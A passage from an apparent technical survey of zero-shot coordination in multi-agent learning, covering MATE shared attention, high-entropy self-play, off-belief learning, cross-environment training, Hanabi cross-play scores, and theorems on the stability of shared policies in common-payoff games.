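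Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a written principle to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace. In the cat/dog game, the models that chose their own moves always revealed the animal and earned the safe 5. But the principle backfired in a ten-round version of the game, where players can establish a code and keep using it. Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself. With the principle, it took the safe option every round and earned 50. A ban on arbitrary conventions is too broad if it covers those that partners can establish during play.

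### A signal within the episode

Communication can break a tie between equally good options. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) studies players who have to choose the same one of two actions. If they favour neither action and can't communicate, each can only toss a coin, but exchanging messages lets them settle on one action and coordinate perfectly.

In 2026, Benintendi and colleagues applied this idea to learning agents with a method called MATE ("Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming"). It is inspired by *joint attention*, the human ability to follow another person's gaze and settle on the same object. In their *Card Alignment Game*, mentioned earlier, two players must pick the same card out of five. Each player points at cards for seven steps, then privately chooses one, and the pair scores 1 if the choices match. Other-play shuffles the colours and positions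 separately for each player during training, so the players cannot use either as a convention.

MATE adds three things to an ordinary IPPO agent:

- **Other-play** removes conventions based on colours or positions.
- **Shared attention** shows each agent where its partner was looking. Every agent's network produces an attention map, which gives a weight to each region of the image. At each step, the agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra input, translated into its own labels.
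- **An object-level loss** teaches the agent to look at the objects that its partner is about to look at.

The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2T} \sum_{t,\,e} \big[\, q_{2,t}(e) \log p_{1,t}(e) + q_{1,t}(e) \log p_{2,t}(e) \,\big],$$

where the sum runs over all time steps $t$ and objects $e$, and $T$ is the length of the episode. To obtain $p_{1,t}(e)$, the program adds up agent 1's attention at step $t$ over the region that object $e$ covers. The target $q_{2,t}(e)$ is higher for objects that agent 2 will attend to soon. In the card game, each step of delay reduces an object's weight by a tenth. The loss is low when both agents keep their attention on the same object, but it doesn't specify which object that should be.

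| Task | IPPO, self-play | IPPO, cross-play | MATE, self-play | MATE, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card Alignment Game | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| OvercookedV2 | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

The clearest result comes from the card game, where other-play alone did no better than the 20% success rate of random choice, even with its own training partners. All three parts of MATE were necessary. Without other-play, agents scored perfectly with their training partners but fell to chance with others, so they had used attention as another private code. Without the object-level loss, they also stayed at chance. Without the partner's map, they did no better than other-play alone.

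The learned policy could still be better. If the players could see each other's pointing, they could use the lever strategy and keep pointing at a card once they had both chosen it. If they never chose the same card, they could guess between the last two. With seven practice steps, this would succeed in more than 99% of games.

In Level-Based Foraging, two agents on a grid have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and both must be at an apple to pick it up. Any apple is a reasonable target, but the agents waste time if they head for different ones. MATE nearly doubled IPPO's cross-play score in this task and also improved self-play, which suggests that even agents trained together had trouble agreeing on a target.

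The evidence from OvercookedV2 is weaker. Benintendi and colleagues used a kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe. MATE scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 125.3 (standard error 14.4) for IPPO with a stronger incentive to act randomly and 116.8 (standard error 10.9) for other-play, but these differences could be due to chance. The agents also had limited opportunities to use the signal, since their fields of view overlapped in only 262 of the 400 time steps.

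MATE also changes the conditions of the problem. It needs an object detector during training, so someone has to decide which objects matter. During play, each agent must be able to see and read its partner's attention map. Designers would have to agree on a format for these maps, whereas other-play assumes only that they agree on a learning rule. People have no such map to share, although eye tracking might provide a substitute. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with artificial partners, all with the same network architecture.

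## Can ordinary training produce symmetric policies?

The methods described so far all add something to self-play, such as relabelled partners, an averaging step or a view of where the partner is looking. In November 2025, Forkel and colleagues showed that plain self-play can also produce symmetric policies without anyone listing the symmetries if one common training setting is much higher than usual.

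### Rewarding randomness

That setting is the *entropy coefficient*. Entropy measures how random a policy is after a given history:

$$\text{Ent}(\pi^i(\cdot \mid \tau^i)) = -\sum_{a^i} \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i) \log \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i).$$

It is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A policy gradient method repeatedly nudges the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the return. Designers usually add a small push towards higher entropy so that agents keep trying alternatives. The combined update is

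$$F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \text{Ent}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t))\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient. If each action has its own adjustable parameter after each history, the two pushes balance when the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is its expected return. This is the same exploration rule that defines expected return symmetries.

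In the three-action game, suppose both players give actions 1 and 2 the same probability $a$. If one player moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from action 2 to action 1, action 1 becomes worth $4\varepsilon$ more to the partner and action 2 $4\varepsilon$ less. Under the exponential rule, the partner responds by moving $4a\varepsilon/\alpha$ in the same direction. Each response is therefore larger than the last if $\alpha$ is below $4a$, and a convention forms, while the imbalance dies out if $\alpha$ is above $4a$. The rule also requires $a/(1-2a) = e^{-2a/\alpha}$, so the threshold is about $\alpha = 1.10$. This agrees with the experiments of Forkel and colleagues, whose agents broke the symmetry at $\alpha = 1.0$ and kept it at $\alpha = 1.2$.

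The symmetric policy is too random to play well. At $\alpha = 1.2$, each player chooses actions 1 and 2 with probability 0.28 each and action 3 with probability 0.44, and the pair earns only 0.69 on average. We can fix this by making the policy *greedy* after training, so that it always takes its most probable action. Both players then always choose action 3 and earn 1. This works because the most probable action also has the highest expected return, although that return is calculated for a partner who still acts randomly.

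### One destination from every start

Forkel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem assumes a *tabular softmax* policy, which stores a separate number for every action after every history and turns these numbers into probabilities. It also assumes *gradient flow*, which is idealised training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, every finite Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold above which training reaches the same joint policy from every starting point. That policy is equivariant under all symmetries of the task, and since every run produces it, cross-play scores equal self-play scores.

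The proof starts with the extreme case in which only entropy affects the update. The update then has a single fixed point, the uniformly random policy, and corrects any small departure from it. When $\alpha$ is large but finite, rewards also have a small effect. This shifts the fixed point slightly but, by the implicit function theorem, doesn't create a second one nearby. For starting points far from the random policy, the proof uses the fact that returns in a finite task are bounded. This limits their effect on the parameters, while the effect of entropy grows with $\alpha$. For large enough $\alpha$, entropy therefore moves the policy from any starting point into the region that has only one fixed point.

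The policy $\theta^*$ is equivariant because it is the only resting point of training, where the update $F$ is zero. Relabelling a policy and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then relabelling, so $F(\phi(\theta)) = \phi(F(\theta))$. Since $F(\theta^*) = 0$, it follows that $F(\phi(\theta^*)) = 0$, so the relabelled policy is also a resting point. There is only one resting point, so $\phi(\theta^*) = \theta^*$, and the designer does not need to know $\phi$ for this to hold.

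Real training uses noisy gradient estimates and finite step sizes. The original version of the theorem covered this case too, but Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim in an erratum. They still conjecture that it holds. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks either, so its relevance to large games has to be tested by experiment.

The result also depends on how entropy enters the training. A popular alternative, *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, treats entropy as part of the reward, so agents learn to seek out situations where they can act randomly. Suppose the three-action game continues for a second round whenever the players earn 2, and each player then picks one of ten actions that all give no reward. A pair with a fixed convention always reaches the second round and can collect a total entropy of $2\ln 10 \approx 4.6$ there.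 A pair that plays at random throughout collects about 3.2 over the whole game, because it reaches the second round only two times in nine. Raising $\alpha$ therefore strengthens the incentive to adopt a convention. The ordinary update avoids this because it makes agents more random in the situations they reach, without rewarding them for reaching those situations.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues tested the idea with IPPO. They varied the entropy coefficient, kept the other settings fairly standard, and had the agents act greedily after training. The table compares a coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players). In the last two columns, the network's memory holds only public information, and the cards in other players' hands enter the network through a separate path.

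| Players | Low entropy, self-play | Low entropy, cross-play | High entropy, self-play | High entropy, cross-play | High entropy, public memory, self-play | High entropy, public memory, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

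With two players, the higher coefficient raised cross-play scores by 9 points and lowered self-play scores by 0.03 points. The improvement was larger in bigger teams, where low-entropy agents from different runs almost always lost all their lives. Each figure comes from only four or five training runs, but Forkel and colleagues trained new agents after choosing 0.05, so the two-player result doesn't come from selecting a lucky set of runs.

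Two designers wouldn't have to agree on the exact coefficient, because agents trained with different values also played together almost perfectly, provided both values were high and close to each other. Networks without memory needed much higher coefficients than networks with memory, possibly because an agent that sees only the latest observation has to rely on very specialised codes.

Besides entropy, a PPO parameter called $\lambda$ affects cross-play. PPO trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how well the game is going, and $\lambda$ controls how much the learner relies on those estimates rather than on the rewards that follow. A critic with slightly different errors for red and blue can push the policy towards one of them. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05, cross-play was 24.48 at $\lambda = 0.9$ but only 16.18 at $\lambda = 0.8$, while self-play hardly changed. At $\lambda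 = 1$, both scores were 14.96, so the agents were perfectly compatible but much weaker.

In Overcooked, cross-play in some kitchens kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.5. Forkel and colleagues know of no earlier Overcooked work that used more than 0.1, and some used as little as 0.005. Symmetry may not be the main reason for this improvement. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) points out that a more random training partner takes the agent into more situations and that, because the partner's actions reveal less, the agent relies more on facts than on codes. Since most failures in the original Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, wider experience alone could explain much of the gain there.

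### When too much randomness prevents coordination

In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play. Having them act greedily after training didn't help. Some strategies work only if both partners carry them out reliably, and agents can't discover these strategies while acting mostly at random.

The cat/dog game is a small example of this. When the penalty for revealing the pet is 3, high-entropy training finds the best symmetric policy, in which Alice reveals the pet and Bob guesses correctly, for a return of 7. Forkel and colleagues then raised the penalty to 8. The trained agents bailed out for a return of 1, although revealing the pet would still have earned them 2.

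The exponential rule explains why. At $\alpha = 8.1$, a Bob who has seen the pet names it correctly about 71% of the time, guesses wrong 6% of the time and otherwise bails out, so revealing earns about 6.7 before its cost. At a cost of 3, this leaves Alice with 3.7, which is better than bailing, but at a cost of 8 it leaves her with −1.3. Bob is reliable enough to justify the higher cost only when $\alpha$ falls below about 4. A calculation like the one for the three-action game shows that the light codes start to form as soon as $\alpha$ falls below about 8, and a working code costs less than revealing. No single value of $\alpha$ therefore makes Bob reliable enough and also prevents the codes. Other-play avoids this problem if the designer supplies the symmetry, because either code is then worth 0, bailing 1 and revealing 2.

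High entropy can also produce a symmetric policy that isn't the best one. Suppose two players earn 3 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, earn 2 if both choose action 3, and otherwise earn nothing. Against a nearly random partner, actions 1 and 2 earn more on average than action 3. The greedy policy therefore splits its choices evenly between them and earns 1.5 on average, although always choosing action 3 would earn 2.

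### Ignoring what a partner's actions might mean

*Off-belief learning* (OBL) addresses arbitrary conventions at a different point, when an agent interprets its partner's actions. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green conveys that fact, but it can also convey that the card is safe to play, only if both players share that convention. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train agents that start from the fact alone.

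The method takes a fixed reference policy $\pi_0$ and learns a new policy $\pi_1$. The agent interprets all past actions as if $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but expects everyone to follow $\pi_1$ from now on:

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big].$$

Here $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ is what agent $i$ would believe about the full history $\tau$ if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far, $s$ is the current state, $\tau'$ is the history after action $a$, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected return from then on. If $\pi_0$ is uniformly random, the agent infers nothing about what a partner knows from the partner's choice of action. It still learns the facts that the action reveals under the rules, such as which cards are green.

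This gives a unique answer in games where players take turns. The reference policy fixes all beliefs in advance, so the last player's decision is an ordinary choice under uncertainty. Solving it determines the decision before it, and so on back to the start. The new policy again follows the exponential rule, which handles ties. Because a uniformly random $\pi_0$ is unchanged by every relabelling, the unique $\pi_1$ must be equivariant, by the same argument as for high-entropy training.

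Separating the past from the future also avoids the problem that ladders of agents have in the cat/dog game, where Alice doesn't reveal the pet because she expects a random reply. An OBL agent expects a competent reply, so when revealing the pet lowers the reward by 5, it still does so and gets a net reward of 5 with partners from any training run.

The designer can repeat the procedure, using each level's policy as the reference for the next. At level 2, the agent interprets hints as coming from a sensible player who shares useful facts. This brings conventions back, but in an order that should be the same for every designer. Hu and colleagues trained four levels in two-player Hanabi, with five runs each, and compared them with other-play on the same network. Clone Bot is an agent that imitates human games.

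| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score shows that two players can reach nearly 21 points in Hanabi without any conventions. These agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. When paired with the human-like bot, level 4 agents did almost twice as well as other-play agents, probably because agents at each level rely only on partners sharing useful facts in the way the level below does.

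OBL requires past actions to reinterpret. If two players must pick the same one of two levers at once, there are none, and OBL is the same as self-play. The designer can put the moves in order and hide the first player's choice from the second, but the resulting policy may depend on the order. OBL also requires a simulator. During training, a separate *belief model* predicts the agent's hidden cards, and the simulator plays out the next moves from that prediction.

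The belief model can fail in situations it hasn't seen. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues tried to make the agents more robust by having those at each level also practise with agents from the levels just above and below, and by training the belief model on these games too. This raised the cross-play score to 24.30 at level 5, whereas ordinary OBL in their experiments peaked at 24.10 and then declined. Forkel and colleagues also got 24.30 from their own six-level version. One run took more than 240 hours on a GPU, compared with more than 40 hours for a high-entropy run.

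### Training in many environments

A convention can also fail because it depends on details of the environment where the agents learned it. In *cross-environment cooperation* (CEC), each pair trains by ordinary self-play, but the environment changes between episodes. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) first tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* on a small grid where two agents had to reach different green squares. Agents trained on one fixed grid can learn "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. CEC agents, trained with random starting positions and goals, scored 0.931 in cross-play on the fixed grid, although they had never seen it. A player who already knew how to respond to either convention would score 0.955.

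For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. CEC agents did not train in the five standard kitchens, but they did better there in cross-play than agents that had, whether by self-play or with a varied population of partners. In 100 other new kitchens, the population-trained agents scored nothing.

Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. CEC outscored self-play and population training but scored lower than E3T, whose agents had trained in those kitchens with a partly random partner. People nevertheless rated CEC more highly as a partner, and it bumped into them least often. It may have lost some points by adapting to people who were playing badly.

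CEC has no guarantee like those for high-entropy training and OBL. Both agents see the same kitchen, so a habit that works in every kitchen, such as always circling clockwise, could survive training and differ between runs. Jha and colleagues tested this by pairing CEC agents with agents from other methods, and the CEC agents still did well. The researchers suggest Hanabi as a future test, but it would be a hard one because shuffling the deck already varies the game, and a code such as "the fifth colour means discard" works with every deck.

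### Comparing Hanabi scores across papers

The table brings together two-player cross-play scores from this section and earlier ones. "Q-learning" means recurrent networks that learn action values.

| Method | Base algorithm | Year | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | SAD | 2020 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | SAD | 2020 | 15.32 |
| Other-play + auxiliary task | SAD | 2020 | 22.07 |
| Other-play + auxiliary task | Q-learning | 2021 | 21.77 |
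| OBL, level 4 | Q-learning | 2021 | 23.76 |
| Self-play | Q-learning | 2022 | 10.53 |
| Equivariant coordinator, 10 relabellings | SAD | 2022 | 16.08 |
| OBL, then symmetrized | Q-learning | 2022 | 23.89 |
| Off-team OBL, level 5 | Q-learning | 2022 | 24.30 |
| Self-play | IPPO | 2025 | 4.02 |
| Other-play, learned symmetries | IPPO | 2025 | 21.64 |
| Self-play, low entropy | IPPO | 2025 | 15.45 |
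| OBL, level 6 | IPPO | 2025 | 24.30 |
| Self-play, high entropy | IPPO | 2025 | 24.45 |

High-entropy IPPO holds the current record, at 24.45 or 24.46 depending on the network. Scores can't rise much further because some deck shuffles make a perfect 25 impossible.

The self-play baselines' cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 15.45. Part of the difference comes from the base algorithm. SAD helps partners read extra meaning into each other's moves, which also helps them build private codes. Network design, the auxiliary task and the critic's settings matter too. Chance may matter as much. When Forkel and colleagues trained four more low-entropy agents with the same entropy coefficient and the same $\lambda$, cross-play was 22.78 instead of 15.45. Four agents make only six pairs, so the average depends heavily on how many pairs happen to share a convention. The benefit of high entropy in two-player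 Hanabi could therefore be anywhere from under 2 points to 9, even though the high-entropy score barely changed on a second attempt.

These differences weaken the case that symmetry has to be built into the network. Muglich and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it does, after the symmetrizer improved agents trained with other-play. But those agents were trained without the auxiliary task, and even with the symmetrizer they scored well below the 22.07 that other-play had already reached with that task. High-entropy IPPO then scored higher still, with no built-in symmetry and no list of symmetries. Its self-play and cross-play scores differ by only 0.03, so a symmetric architecture would have almost no gap to close in the two-player game.

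Supplying symmetries may still be useful elsewhere. Other-play solves the expensive cat/dog game, where high entropy fails, and designers can combine the two. In Yokai, Wolski and colleagues found that the higher of two entropy coefficients improved other-play agents with every type of network they tried. A fair test of built-in symmetry would add it to a well-tuned baseline and use enough runs to rule out luck.

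A high score in this table is also weak evidence of how well an agent will play with partners trained in other ways. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) found that both other-play and OBL agents did worse when paired with agents trained by different algorithms. Even OBL's score of 23.76 fell to 16.76 with the human-like bot.

Language models can play a game without any training on it. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested two models now more than a year old, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, in Hanabi. They averaged 14.9 and 11.3 with copies of themselves. Mixed teams scored in between, without the collapse that is common among agents trained by self-play. But newer models can still fail to coordinate in simpler games. In the cat/dog game, Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 revealed the pet about 75% of the time. When they told it that its partner was an identical copy, it revealed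 the pet only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on whether the pet was a cat or a dog, which told its partner nothing.

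## Is the best shared policy stable?

Most of the symmetries so far relabelled actions, such as equal levers or card colours, but agents can be interchangeable too. A company may run the same software on all its vehicles, and researchers often train one network for a whole team, which shrinks the search and pools the agents' experience. The best joint policy may not be one that all the agents share. Even so, Emmons and colleagues proved in 2022 that once the shared policy is locally optimal, changing a single agent's policy cannot improve the team. Changing two agents' policies together can often still improve it.

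### Two taxis

The taxi example from the first section shows both effects. The payoff there is 2 if the taxis take different groups of passengers and 1 if they drive to the same place. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second taxi drive to work. The expected payoff is

$$U(p, q) = 1 + p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Taxis with a shared policy have $p = q$, so they earn $1 + 2p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, where the taxis flip fair coins and earn 1.5.

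Suppose the owner reprograms the first taxi to drive to work every time. The second taxi still tosses a coin, so the two still go to different places half the time and earn 1.5. Any other value of $p$ gives the same result. Both taxis tossing a coin is a *Nash equilibrium*, since neither can gain by changing alone.

To see what happens when both taxis change, write $p = 1/2 + x$ and $q = 1/2 + y$. Then

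$$U = \tfrac32 - 2xy.$$

The payoff falls if both taxis favour the same destination, because $xy$ is then positive, and rises if they favour different ones. Flipping coins is the best policy the taxis can share, but if their policies can differ, an arbitrarily small joint change could improve the payoff.

A Nash equilibrium can also be a bad shared policy. If each group is large enough to need both taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, but now $U = 1/2 + 2xy$, so it is the worst policy the taxis could share.

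### Why one agent can't improve on a shared optimum

Emmons and colleagues study *common-payoff games*, in which each agent chooses a strategy, meaning a probability distribution over its actions, and all agents receive the same payoff. An action can be a complete plan for a long task, so these games include Dec-POMDPs.

The designer picks a group $G$ of agent swaps that leave the payoff unchanged. As in the first section, these swaps sort the agents into orbits, where the orbit of agent $i$ is $G(i) = \{\rho(i) : \rho \in G\}$. A joint strategy is *invariant* under $G$ if agents in the same orbit share a strategy.

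The best payoff a shared policy can achieve depends on the choice of $G$. In another of the paper's examples, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, and each holds either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two next to it. The group gets 2 if it can reach both food and drink, 1 if only drink, and 0 if only food. If $G$ contains all the rotations of the square, the four butlers form one orbit and must share a strategy. The best one is to hold drink with probability $2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.59$, which earns each group about 1.66 on average. If $G$ contains only the identity and the half-turn, opposite corners form two separate orbits. One pair can then hold food and the other drink, and every group gets 2.

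The theorem applies to either choice of $G$. An invariant joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no nearby invariant strategy earns more. So if equivalent agents can't gain by making small changes together, no single agent can gain by changing its own strategy, however large the change.

The proof starts by supposing the opposite. Say the current payoff is $V$, and agent 1 could raise it by $g > 0$ by switching to action $a$. Let all $k$ agents in its orbit independently switch to $a$ with a small probability $p$, and otherwise act as before. With probability $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, exactly one of them switches. Because the agents are interchangeable, the gain is $g$ whichever one it is. Two or more switch with a probability of order $p^2$. That might be disastrous, but for small enough $p$ it happens too rarely to matter:

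$$U_{\text{new}} = V + kpg + O(p^2).$$

The new joint strategy is still invariant, can be made as close to the old one as we like, and has a higher payoff, so the old one was not a local optimum.

With two agents, the argument reduces to one derivative, as *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) shows. Let $A$ be the payoff matrix, which is symmetric because swapping the agents doesn't change the payoff, and let both agents play $x$. If both move a small fraction of the way towards another strategy $y$, the payoff changes at the rate $2(y-x)^\top A x$. If only one moves, the rate is half that, $(y-x)^\top A x$. At a shared optimum the first rate can't be positive, so the second can't be either. A lone agent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so if a small step towards $y$ doesn't raise it, switching to $y$ entirely doesn't either.

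Parts of this result were already known. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner pointed out in 1972 that the best joint strategy overall is a Nash equilibrium. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used similar properties of common-payoff games to study voters who want the same outcome but have different information. Emmons and colleagues require only a local optimum, which is usually the most that gradient training can find. They conjectured that the result also holds for symmetries that rename actions, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*. The best equivariant joint policy, which other-play looks for, is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

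The theorem implies that once a team trained with parameter sharing reaches a local optimum, training one agent further while the others stay frozen can't raise the team's reward. To raise the reward, the designer has to change at least two agents. The same holds with several competing teams. For example, if each taxi company's shared policy is locally optimal against the others, no single taxi can improve its own company's result.

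Neural networks don't always meet the theorem's conditions. Verifying that training has reached a local optimum is hard. The proof also requires that an agent can randomise over complete plans, whereas a network usually randomises at each step. The two are equivalent only if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. Finally, the proof relies on moving a little probability onto a single action. A robot controller that draws its movements from a bell curve can't do this, because it can only shift or widen the whole curve.

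### When several agents change together

The second theorem shows that, in *non-degenerate* games, a shared optimum is stable under small simultaneous changes by several agents if and only if no agent randomises. This includes changes that make equivalent agents differ.

Suppose first that every agent has a fixed action. If one agent switches to another action with small probability, the expected payoff falls in proportion to that probability. Several agents deviating at once might raise the payoff, but this happens much more rarely, so the losses outweigh any gain. If agents instead randomise, each is indifferent between the actions in its mix, so these first-order losses vanish. Because payoffs vary across combinations of these actions, some combination must do better than the current average. The agents can improve by each making its part of that combination slightly more likely, as the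 two taxis do.

Non-degeneracy excludes ties that would break this argument. When agents have fixed actions, at most one of them may be indifferent to an alternative. When they randomise, the random choices must affect the payoff. The three-action game from the first section fails the first condition. If both players always choose action 3, they earn 1, and either could switch to action 1 without changing the payoff. If both switch with a small probability $\delta$, they earn $1 + \delta^2$ on average. Always choosing action 3 is a Nash equilibrium and the best policy that treats actions 1 and 2 alike, but training partners can leave it together at no risk.

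A safe policy can be much more secure than that. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose $a$, $b$ or $c$. If all choose $a$, they earn 1. If exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$, they earn slightly more, $1 + \epsilon$. Anything else earns 0. Robots with a shared policy can attempt the second arrangement only by randomising. If each chooses $b$ with probability $\beta$ and $c$ otherwise, they succeed with probability

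$$10\,\beta\,(1-\beta)^9,$$

which is highest at $\beta = 1/10$, where it equals $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. Always choosing $a$ is clearly better, and it would remain so unless the other arrangement paid more than about 2.6. It is also stable under small joint changes, because a robot that leaves $a$ alone brings the payoff down to 0.

Shared policies that randomise tend not to last if the agents keep learning separately. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) proves that in almost every game with identical payoffs, agents who gradually move towards their best responses end up at fixed actions, from almost every starting point. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites a similar result for a broad family of learning rules. This helps a single pair of taxis, which drift towards different destinations and earn 2. But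 another pair may drift the opposite way, so a taxi from one pair may clash with a taxi from the other.

### How often does the best shared policy randomise?

Emmons and colleagues tested this on GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate games. They used two to five agents with two to five actions each, and sampled 100 games for each combination. For every game they searched for the best shared strategy 20 times from random starting points. Ten searches used SLSQP, a standard optimisation method. The other ten used the *replicator dynamic*, a model from evolutionary biology in which actions that do better than average become more common. They treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum because computing the true optimum is NP-hard.

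In one type of game, all payoffs were random. The table shows how often the best shared strategy randomised, which means it was unstable under joint changes.

| Agents | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions | 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 38% | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| 4 | 42% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 45% | 48% | 49% | 47% |

With two agents and two actions, the best shared strategy randomises when choosing different actions gives a higher payoff than either matching pair. The three payoffs are independent and random, so this happens with probability exactly 1/3, close to the 36% in the sample.

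In the other type of game, agents always earned the highest payoffs by all choosing the same action, and the best shared strategy never randomised. How common instability is in practice therefore depends on how often tasks reward agents for acting differently, which is hard to estimate from random payoff tables.

The searches were less reliable. A single run found the best known strategy up to 93% of the time in the smallest random games. In the matching games with five agents and five actions, the replicator dynamic found it only 24% of the time, barely more often than picking one of the five actions at random. Taking the best of ten runs raised the success rate to at least 87% in every setting. These rates may be slightly too high, because all 20 searches could have missed the true optimum.

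### Small errors and large losses

Real agents' payoffs may differ slightly, perhaps because their owners have different preferences or a learned reward model contains errors. If each agent's payoff differs from the shared payoff by at most $\epsilon$, no agent can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by leaving the shared optimum. Emmons and colleagues prove a similar bound for imperfect training. If the joint strategy is within $\delta$ of a local optimum in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), no agent can gain more than $4\delta$ times the largest absolute payoff. In the taxi example, if $\delta$ is 0.01, no taxi can gain more than 0.08.

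These bounds limit an agent's incentive to change, but not the damage if several agents act on that incentive at once. Suppose each taxi's owner values the trip to work very slightly more. Driving to work is then very slightly better for each taxi while the other tosses a coin. If both taxis switch to driving to work at the same time, the team's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

Emmons and colleagues measured this effect in the random games whose best shared strategy was unstable. They made the worst possible tiny change to the payoffs and then let every agent switch to its best response at once. On average, the original payoff fell by 56% to 65% with two agents, depending on the number of actions, and by 77% to 90% with five. This is a worst case that agents would avoid by updating one at a time, because each could take the previous change into account.

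### Symmetry from uncertain roles

All of this also applies to agents that differ physically. For example, a company might write one program for all its taxis before knowing where each will start or what equipment it will carry, so the program has to be a plan for every situation. If the situations are assigned at random, without favouring any taxi, swapping two taxis' plans doesn't change the expected payoff. The game of choosing plans is therefore fully symmetric, even though the taxis will later differ and the town may be asymmetric. Emmons and colleagues call this the *veil of ignorance*, after John Rawls's thought experiment about people who choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

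In their example, two robots reach a resource that only one can use. Each robot privately learns whether its need is high or low, with equal probability. The resource is worth 6 to the team if a robot with high need gets it and 4 if a robot with low need does. Each robot then acts cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it.

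A robot with low need should always be cautious. If a robot with high need is aggressive with probability $p$, the expected payoff is

$$5 + \tfrac12 p - \tfrac32 p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 1/6$. The best shared plan therefore earns $121/24 \approx 5.04$, barely more than the 5 that two robots earn by always being cautious. (The paper gives 4.28, which is an arithmetic slip.) A plan in which only the first robot is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, earns 5.25. Knowing its own need lets a robot with a shared plan adapt its behaviour, but it doesn't settle who should give way when both needs are high.

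### Stable but poor

A shared policy can be a Nash equilibrium and still earn little. In the ten-robot game, the mixture of one-tenth $b$ and nine-tenths $c$ succeeds 39% of the time. It is also a local optimum among shared strategies, so no robot can improve on it alone, although all ten would do much better by choosing $a$. Learning can easily end at this mixture. If the robots start with an equal chance of each action, any nine of them are nine times as likely to choose one $b$ and eight $c$'s as to choose nine $a$'s, so the tenth does best with $c$. As $c$ becomes more common, $b$ also becomes more useful than $a$, and under the replicator dynamic the robots settle on the mixture.

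Restarting from other points helps, but it can't guarantee the best result. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, Ghosh and Hollender (2024) studied the easier problem of finding any equilibrium in which two agents share a strategy. They proved that finding one to very high precision is as hard as a broad class of problems that gradient descent can solve but for which no fast general method is known. At moderate precision, gradient descent is fast enough. If the agents may use different strategies, a computer can find the best result by picking the largest number in the payoff table.

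Even the best shared policy can be worse than doing nothing. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider $N$ identical agents that must each choose one of $N$ lanes. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team's reward, and an agent that shares a lane subtracts $c$. A perfect assignment earns $N$. Agents with a shared policy and nothing to tell them apart do best by choosing lanes uniformly at random, because this gives each lane the highest possible chance of holding exactly one agent. The expected reward per agent is

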